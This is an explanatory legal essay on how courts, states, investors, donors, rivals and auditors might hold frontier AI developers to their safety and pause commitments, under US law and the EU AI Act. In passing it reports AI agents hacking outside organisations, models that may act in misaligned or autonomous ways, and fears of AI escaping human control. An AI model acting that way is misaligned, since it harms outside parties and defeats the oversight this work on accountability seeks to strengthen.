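An order to complete a named test is fairly easy to supervise. The freeze on more capable models is much harder, first because "more capable" is hard to define. A new model might be better at mathematics, worse at writing and less likely to help a criminal. A developer that wrongly guessed the order didn't cover such a model would risk contempt of court, so a judge would have to choose tests and thresholds.

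California appeal courts have sometimes refused to let judges do this kind of work under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2007, one upheld a refusal to hear a claim that a group of nursing homes had too few nurses, partly because a judge would have had to monitor staffing at many homes and a state agency was better placed to do so. Measuring the capability of a frontier model is harder than counting nursing hours. Developers can also argue that Congress should decide the matter. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News suggested that federal lawmakers might regulate AI now that Democrats have won control.

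Another problem is that a trial may be years away. The nonprofits could ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, but a California judge who grants one must normally require the plaintiff to guarantee that it will cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a six-month freeze would cost the developers $20 billion, no nonprofit could guarantee anything close to that amount. A guarantee for a two-week delay to run one test might be affordable if the judge set it low. Public agencies do not have to provide a guarantee.

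A nonprofit that wins gets no share of any penalty, but a California judge can order the losing side to pay the nonprofit's legal fees if the case enforced an important right and significantly benefited the public. This encourages plaintiffs to bring suits they expect to win, but it doesn't offer the profit that Landes and Posner thought would lead to over-enforcement. If a long case fails, the nonprofit's donors or lawyers bear the cost.

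### Why federal court is harder

California's courts can hear cases that a federal court would have to turn away. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete, personal injury that is already happening or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to do something about it. State courts do not have to apply this test, which is a good reason to sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The developers might try to move the nonprofits' case to federal court, but this is difficult when the claims rest on California law and several defendants have their headquarters in the state. A federal judge who found that the nonprofits lacked federal standing would normally have to send the case back.

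Federal courts can be generous in granting standing to people who have already changed their lives because of a danger. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people had stopped fishing and swimming in a South Carolina river because a company was discharging too much mercury into it. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the environment. The US Supreme Court still let the case go ahead, because the residents' fear was reasonable and they had lost the use of the river. The Court also held that penalties paid to the government could help the residents by deterring further discharges.

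The court was stricter about risk in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports it had sent to businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false alerts. The court said a risk may still support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial enough. It also held that Congress cannot create standing merely by giving people a right to sue, so even a federal citizen suit for AI would require a concrete injury.

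*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) weakened the argument that diverting resources gives a group standing. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal rules that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations said they had spent time and money studying the drug and campaigning against the rules. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge, holding that a group cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose something. A nonprofit that shifts staff to work on AI risk might therefore have standing in California's courts but not in federal court.

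A catastrophe would be a concrete enough injury to sue over, but only after it happened. Suppose a skipped test creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Each person's risk of dying is then about 1 in 8,000. Federal judges have accepted smaller risks. In 2006 an appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council sue over a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although the rule gave each person only about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. The group had almost half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get the disease.

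The size of the risk may therefore matter less than how well a plaintiff can prove it. Scientists had a model of how ozone loss causes cancer, but the 1 percent in the AI example is a guess. A judge would want to know how a skipped test leads to a disaster, which depends largely on what a future model can do and who misuses it. Stopping one developer might also do little good if another released a similar model a month later. The evidence might become strong only when it was too late for a lawsuit to prevent the harm.

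Ordinary customers can satisfy the federal test much more easily, even when they want AI to move faster. Four paying chatbot users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that the companies violated antitrust law by agreeing in September to slow AI development, and that the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They still have to prove an agreement and a loss, but their claimed injury, overpaying for a subscription, is a familiar kind, unlike the fear of dying in an AI disaster. The suit also shows that private enforcement can work against safety commitments, because developers may avoid making joint promises that customers could sue them for keeping.

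### An earlier attempt to freeze ChatGPT

In June 2023, 16 anonymous plaintiffs brought a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in California. Their 157-page *Class Action Complaint* (2023) included claims under privacy statutes, a computer-fraud statute and the Unfair Competition Law. Like the 2026 complaint, it quoted Altman's remark about the end of the world.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported that the plaintiffs wanted a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products and on their development. They also wanted OpenAI to set up an independent council to approve uses of its products, improve its cybersecurity, compensate the people whose data it had taken, and adopt safety measures to stop the technology from surpassing human intelligence.

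The plaintiffs withdrew the case that September, so no judge ruled on the freeze. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a similar complaint, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, partly because it contained so much general material about the dangers of AI that he could hardly assess the legal claims. He allowed the *Cousart* plaintiffs to try again.

The 2023 plaintiffs alleged a more personal injury than the nonprofits do, since they said OpenAI had taken their private information. But that injury did not match the remedy they sought. A judge who agreed with them could have ordered OpenAI to delete the data or pay for it without deciding whether AI might escape human control.

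### What Florida and eight other states can do

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The complaint brings claims under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among others. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

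On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, or misrepresenting its safety. The ban on misrepresentation would come closest to enforcing what OpenAI has told the public. The motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued in November.

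A state has advantages over a nonprofit. It does not have to show that it lost money, and it can seek penalties. Uthmeier also argues that Florida needs to show only that it is likely to win, without separately proving irreparable harm, because the statute expressly allows injunctions (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). If the judge accepts this argument, the state will avoid much of the dispute about how likely a catastrophe is, though it must still show that OpenAI probably broke the law.

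The motion also seeks to make one of Altman's public statements binding. On 23 September he agreed before the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans will stay in control. The motion asked OpenAI to accept the injunction if he was serious. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That reply is consistent with the assurance problem, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue, but it is also consistent with simply wanting to avoid the order.

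OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause the pause. According to WLRN, OpenAI announced the pause on a Friday and Uthmeier filed the motion the following Monday, though Bot Mutiny wrote that the pause came after Florida's filing. The lawsuit itself was almost four months old by then and may have added some pressure.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading users about safety and creating a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure those models are aligned with human values. A strict judge might treat this condition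 as a complete ban. The nonprofits' complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, claims that "there is no reliable method to control" such systems.

Most of the states' allegations concern harm to users, especially children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) mentions delusions, dangerous medical advice, the collection of minors' data and cybersecurity incidents. Pusateri pointed to parental controls and other protections for young users. The states' allegations are easier to prove than a future catastrophe because they involve people ChatGPT has allegedly already harmed.

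The nine states sued only OpenAI, while the nonprofits sued five developers. Private plaintiffs can therefore sue companies that public officials have not. But in these cases the officials have the stronger legal position, and they have already asked for limits on self-improving models. If the nonprofits lose on standing, a judge could still grant a state much of what the nonprofits want from OpenAI.

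### Children and chatbots

California has been more willing to allow private suits when the victim is easy to identify. As enacted in 2025, SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation of its companion chatbot rules seek an injunction, legal fees and the larger of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 lets harmed children sue chatbot operators but limits other private claims.

SB 1119 follows much the same logic as standing law. A child who received dangerous advice from a chatbot can describe what happened to her, and her family may have saved the conversation. A court can compensate her without deciding how fast AI should advance. The limits on other claims protect operators from lawsuits by people who object to how a chatbot works but were not harmed. Under the same logic, a claim over a skipped biological test would usually fail, because skipping the test endangers many people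 without injuring anyone the plaintiffs could name.

A legislature that wanted private enforcement of safety frameworks would have to change this model so that breaking a specific promise is sufficient grounds for a lawsuit and someone other than a victim can sue.

### Private routes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places safety duties directly on developers, or "providers", of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these duties, which it exercises through its AI Office.

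The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Under Article 93, if a developer offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission alone can make that offer binding.

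Outsiders have four main ways to take part:

| Route | Who can use it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office (Article 89) | Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own AI system | The AI Office may investigate the developer |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The Act's scientific panel of independent experts | The Commission may demand information, evaluate the model or order changes |
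| Complaint to a national authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | The authority takes it into account, but cannot enforce the developer's duties under the general-purpose chapter |
| Representative action (Article 110) | Consumer bodies that a member state has approved | A national court may issue an injunction or order compensation |

The Act calls the businesses in the first row downstream providers. A company that sells a medical assistant built on OpenAI's model is one, but a patient who uses the assistant is not. To complain, the company must identify the developer, describe the facts, and specify which rules the developer broke. Downstream providers may notice problems before the public does, because they test models for their own products. But they depend on the developer for access and may not want to annoy it. The Act does not require the AI Office to open a case or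 to respond by any deadline.

The scientific panel has less to lose, since its members must be independent of AI developers. It can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter duties. The panel does not have to prove that the developer broke a promise, so it could raise a danger that the developer's framework ignores. The Commission still decides how to respond. According to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarised, the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-November, after their agents hacked outside organisations, although legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied.

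Of the four routes, only representative actions can reach a court without the regulator's agreement. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws that approved consumer bodies can enforce under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. These bodies can sue over violations that harm or may harm consumers' collective interests. To get an injunction, they don't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless. This removes the hurdle that makes catastrophic risk so difficult to litigate in American federal courts.

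It is unclear whether consumer bodies can use this power against the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 110 adds the whole Act to the list without excluding the chapter on these models, but Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce that chapter. This could mean only that other regulators, such as the national authorities, cannot enforce it, which would leave courts free to hear private claims. It could also mean that a consumer body may sue over the rest of the Act but must leave the duties in that chapter to the Commission.

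The first reading has some support from experience with the Digital Services Act, which also gives the Commission exclusive powers over certain duties of the largest online platforms. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to give Dutch Facebook and Instagram users a lasting choice of a feed that does not rely on profiling. But the ruling was Dutch and concerned a different law, and Meta said it would appeal.

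Even on the first reading, the consumer body would need to show that the developer broke the Act. Breaking a promise in a safety framework does not automatically break the Act. Many developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks them to write and follow such a framework. They can use compliance with the code to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that broke its framework would find this harder, but it could argue that it had managed the risk in another way. The court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the consumer body has produced what it reasonably can.

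A national court unsure about Article 88 could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Such references typically take more than a year, and a developer may release several new models in that time.

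## Can investors, customers, founders or rivals hold a developer to its word?

Investors, customers, donors and rivals can usually point to a loss of their own, such as an overpriced share or a broken contract, so they can establish standing more easily than an advocacy group can. But the remedy depends on that loss. A court may compensate an investor for a developer's lie about testing without ordering the developer to run the test.

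### Investors after Anthropic's listing

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026. The same day, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company already had public shareholders. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026).

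Shareholders in a listed developer have four main ways to sue over a safety promise. The last two depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated, which for Anthropic is Delaware.

| Claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | The registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement | Their loss on the shares, measured from no more than the offer price |
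| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who bought or sold at a distorted price | The company made such a statement knowingly or recklessly, and it caused their loss | The loss that the distortion caused |
| Public-benefit suit | Holders of 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Directors failed to weigh the public benefit properly | Mainly a court order |
| Oversight suit | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Directors in bad faith failed to monitor a central risk | Money for the company, sometimes with reforms |

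Section 11 makes a company liable to investors even for an honest mistake. But in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a buyer must show that her shares came from the offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Someone who bought on the exchange may therefore be unable to prove that her shares did not come from an employee. Rule 10b-5 does not require this proof, and it covers blog posts, interviews and safety frameworks as well as the prospectus, but the investor has to prove a guilty state of mind.

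Both claims fail if the statement was too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which American courts call puffery. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard's investors brought after its chief executive violated the company's ethics code. The judges held that the code expressed aspirations and was not a claim that everyone complied.

Massey Energy's investors did better. After an explosion at one of the company's coal mines killed 29 people in 2010, they sued over its earlier statements about safety, which included figures for its accident rate. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A court can check an accident rate against records much more easily than it can check a claim to care about safety.

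A developer's statements about testing could fall anywhere in this range:

- "We are committed to safety" is almost certainly puffery.
- "An outside laboratory tested this model before release" is a claim of fact, and it is false if no laboratory did.
- "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), it can still mislead investors if the company doesn't hold the belief, or if it left out that it never did the checks a reader would assume lay behind it.
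- "We will have every model tested" is false when made only if the company did not intend to do it. A later change of mind does not make it a lie, though repeating the promise afterwards would.

Federal law gives companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not for forecasts in an initial public offering. Forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus are therefore easier to sue over than similar ones the company makes later.

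### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". An investor could do little to hold the company to that sentence. The prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and warns that the company "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose.

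Statements about what Anthropic already does are more useful to a plaintiff. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company told investors it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programs designed to block misuse. If one of these programs did not exist, or if staff routinely switched off the guardrails for large customers, an investor would have a fairly strong case. A criminal getting past the guardrails would not prove the statement false, because guardrails designed to block misuse can still fail.

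Warnings can also mislead. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's investors sue because the company had said its users' data might be misused when it already had been. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But Anthropic also mentioned the recent cybersecurity incidents there, so a claim that it hid them would be weak. Investors would have a stronger claim if Anthropic had left out an incident it knew about.

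Damages could be large enough to outweigh the gain from releasing a model early. Suppose a false claim about testing raised the share price by $5, and the price fell back when the truth came out. Investors would lose $4.9 billion on the shares in the offering alone, while the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

However, investors recover damages only if the truth lowers the share price, and a fall in price may have little to do with the danger. The price may rise if investors learn that a developer skipped a biological test and are pleased that the model came out a month sooner. As with the state statutes, the developer can also avoid liability by openly dropping the test.

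### Who can enforce a public-benefit purpose?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose is broad and has changed before. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions up to 2024 refer to long-term benefit. Neither wording requires Anthropic to test its models or pause development.

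Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's purpose is to benefit them. Listing the company greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue. Before the listing, plaintiffs needed 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth about $22 billion at the $1.1 trillion valuation that The Tech Portal gives for the shares outstanding. They now need $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A few wealthy donors could buy that many for an advocacy group.

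Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that heard its safety staff's objections and released the model anyway would very probably meet that standard. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said Anthropic has wide leeway even in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

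The law is more useful to a board that wants to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the outlet that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer merely because they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. A benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern. Likewise, Anthropic's directors can defend a costly delay as part of their legal duty, but the law does not force them to delay.

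Anthropic's internal structure gives outside shareholders no other way to enforce its promises. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote, and a trust elects most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that founders and employees together could overrule it. If he is right, even the trust cannot guarantee that the company keeps a safety promise.

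An oversight suit comes closer to enforcing safety itself. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell for having no system to monitor food safety, after the company's contaminated ice cream killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX. Insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise.

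Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so a shareholder would probably have to prove that directors ignored serious warnings. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some board records before they sue, which makes evidence easier to get. But both precedents followed deaths, and a board that monitors a risk carefully and then accepts it has not failed in its oversight.

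### Customers and injured people

If a developer's contract with a hospital chain promises an outside test and the developer skips it, the chain doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. However, it can normally recover only the losses the breach caused, and developers' standard terms tend to cap the amount. A customer that cares about the test itself should ask for the right to see the result and to withhold payment until it arrives.

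People who have no contract with a developer can sue it for negligence if they suffer physical injury or property damage. They must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals could use it. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company might be liable for its own carelessness even though someone else launched the attack.

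A safety framework can help the victim by suggesting that the developer foresaw the danger. Many courts will not hold a company liable for a criminal's unforeseeable acts, but a developer whose framework has a chapter on cyberattacks would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. The developer's prospectus may also help show foresight. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic warned that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

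Second, the framework suggests what reasonable care required. Judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $2 million test would have lowered the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in harm by one percentage point, it would have prevented $10 million in expected harm, so the developer should have run it. The victim will struggle to prove these numbers, but she can point out that the developer thought the test was worth promising.

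The framework's weight as evidence depends on the state. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), where one operagoer had fallen on another in a darkened theatre. The opera's rules required ushers to escort people to their seats in the dark, but the court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

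New York's approach gives developers less reason to weaken their frameworks, but it makes an ambitious framework less useful to the people it was supposed to protect. California law may favour victims more than *Dillenbeck* did. A defendant who breaks a statute there is presumed negligent if the violation injures someone the statute was meant to protect, in the way it was meant to prevent. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, a victim could argue that a developer that skipped a test required by its framework should be presumed negligent. No court appears to have decided this.

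A developer that promises nothing can still be liable for negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If four of five leading developers run a test, the fifth may be negligent for skipping it, even if its own framework doesn't mention it. But if the whole industry drops the test, the victim loses that evidence.

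Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a developer skips a cybersecurity test that would have had a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and a criminal later uses that ability. Under the usual rule, the victim loses because she must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented her injury. In other cases, the victim may never learn that the criminal used AI. A lawsuit over a catastrophe might also recover only part of the damage. Anthropic told investors that the harm could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times.

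### The new European liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

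The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. The court will presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A voluntary framework is not such a requirement, although it could influence how much safety the public was entitled to expect.

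Under the directive, a developer can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer cannot plead ignorance if it skipped a test that would have found the defect. This gives developers a reason to keep their testing promises even when no regulator is watching. But the directive provides only compensation, so someone who learns of a skipped test before any damage occurs cannot use the directive to make the developer run it.

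### Musk v. OpenAI

Founders and donors may care more about having the promise kept than about money. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court in August, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit.

Three claims reached the jury. Musk alleged that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by misusing assets dedicated to a charitable purpose, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach by investing.

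Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions and undo OpenAI's restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). That article puts the money he sought at more than $130 billion, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts it at $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, so a complete victory would have enforced the founding promise, as he understood it, without compensating him.

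After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict of 18 May 2026 was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct as early as 2021.

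Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal that summer, but in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI made an enforceable promise. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit company. Even with a clear promise, most American donors cannot sue over a misused gift unless they reserved that right, because the state attorney general represents the public's interest in charities. A founder who wants an enforceable safety promise should therefore put it in a written gift agreement that states who may sue and what counts as a breach.

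Time limits on lawsuits make it especially hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. A founder may have too little evidence if she sues over the first small change, but may miss the deadline if she waits until the change is obvious. An agreement could help by requiring the developer to certify every year that it still complies, so that each false certificate gives the founder a new claim.

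OpenAI also called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had founded xAI in 2023. A rival's motive gives judges and the public a reason to distrust the person enforcing the promise, though it does not make the claim wrong. The trial still produced information that no regulator had published, including private emails, meeting notes and Brockman's diaries.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

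State officials had already obtained part of what Musk wanted. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states could have gone to court to stop it from turning charitable assets to private use. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and criticism from civic groups, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In October the two attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions:

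- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

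The second condition is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance safety against profit. The third creates a body that can halt a release within days, which no private plaintiff can do. Musk wanted changes the attorneys general did not demand, such as new leadership, but their conditions bear much more directly on safety.

Unlike Musk, the officials did not need to show that anyone had promised them anything, and they acted before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their cooperation. But the conditions give neither donors nor the public a right to enforce them. If a future attorney general loses interest, the committee's independence will matter more than the agreement. Private groups still influenced the result by publicly pressing the officials to act, which cost far less than a three-week trial.

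### A contract to pause

A developer can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that covers false advertising, if a competitor wins customers by lying about its safety tests. The developer has to show that the lie was likely to mislead buyers and hurt its own business. The court can ban the advertisement and award lost profits, but the competitor can comply with the ban by deleting the claim.

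A contract could bind developers more directly. Suppose three of them agree to stop training larger models if an independent evaluator finds that any of their models could design its own successor. They may resume when the evaluator accepts their safeguards, and an arbitration panel settles disputes within days. Each developer also arranges a standby letter of credit for $150 million, which is a bank's promise to pay when it receives a specified document, in this case the panel's certificate of a breach. The developer can dispute the payment afterwards.

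American courts enforce agreed damages if they are a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if they are a penalty meant to force compliance. Suppose three developers agree to a pause, and one would gain $100 million by breaking it while the other two would lose $80 million between them. A court might accept damages of $80 million and reject $150 million, but $80 million would not deter the breach. The developers could include losses that are hard to measure, such as lost researchers and market position, but not the danger to the public, because the public is not a party to the agreement.

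They would also need an outsider with the power to enforce the agreement, because all three could later decide that they would rather race and agree to cancel the contract. The contract could prevent this by naming a safety institute as a beneficiary with its own right to enforce the pause, and by forbidding changes without the institute's consent. The institute would lose no money if the pause collapsed, so the contract should entitle it to seek an order enforcing the pause, not only damages.

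### The antitrust problem

Such a contract might be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, including plain agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in that category, because the parties agree to stop developing and releasing products.

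Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineers' work. The Court thought accepting this argument would undermine the Sherman Act's basic assumption that competition is good. Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by test results, since the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside any transaction. But a company would risk years of litigation and triple damages before finding out whether they were. Chatbot users have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

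Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. The antitrust risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is little risk but also little assurance that the others will pause. A formal agreement between developers carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

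Notification duties, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more credible, but they also make it easier to attack in court because they are evidence that competitors made an agreement. A developer could sign the pause, break it when a rival fell behind, and then argue that its promise was illegal under antitrust law, since courts will not enforce a promise that the Sherman Act forbids. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court let a steel company raise that defence when the trustees of union benefit funds sued for money it had promised them.

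### Ways around the Sherman Act

The simplest proposal is for the Justice Department and the FTC to say which pauses they would judge under the rule of reason. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Developers can also ask the Justice Department how it views a specific plan. But such guidance would not bind courts, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still challenge the pause.

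Congress could protect safety agreements by statute. In his earlier paper, Felstead suggested building on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it replaces triple damages with ordinary ones if the partners notify the government. That law would help developers run tests together, but in its present form it probably would not cover a pause, because it excludes most agreements that restrict a partner's other research.

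Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order developers to pause when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He considers such a law the least likely option in the near term, but developers can ask for it together because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Under the statute, they would no longer need letters of credit to bind each other, but a safety institute could enforce the pause only if Congress gave outsiders the right to sue.

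## Can outside monitors make commitments credible without suing?

A safety institute with no right to sue can still make a developer's promise more credible. It can find a breach, which takes evidence of only one failure. It can certify that the developer kept its word, but for that it needs enough access to be fairly sure there were no serious failures. It can also take evidence of a breach to an official, a large customer or someone else with the power to punish the developer, but that person has to be convinced and willing to act.

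Suppose a developer promised ten tests and skipped one. An auditor who checks three of the ten at random has a 30 percent chance of finding the omission. If she finds nothing wrong, she knows nothing about the other seven. An engineer who knows about the skipped test can expose it without checking the others, but her silence would not show that the developer ran all ten.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

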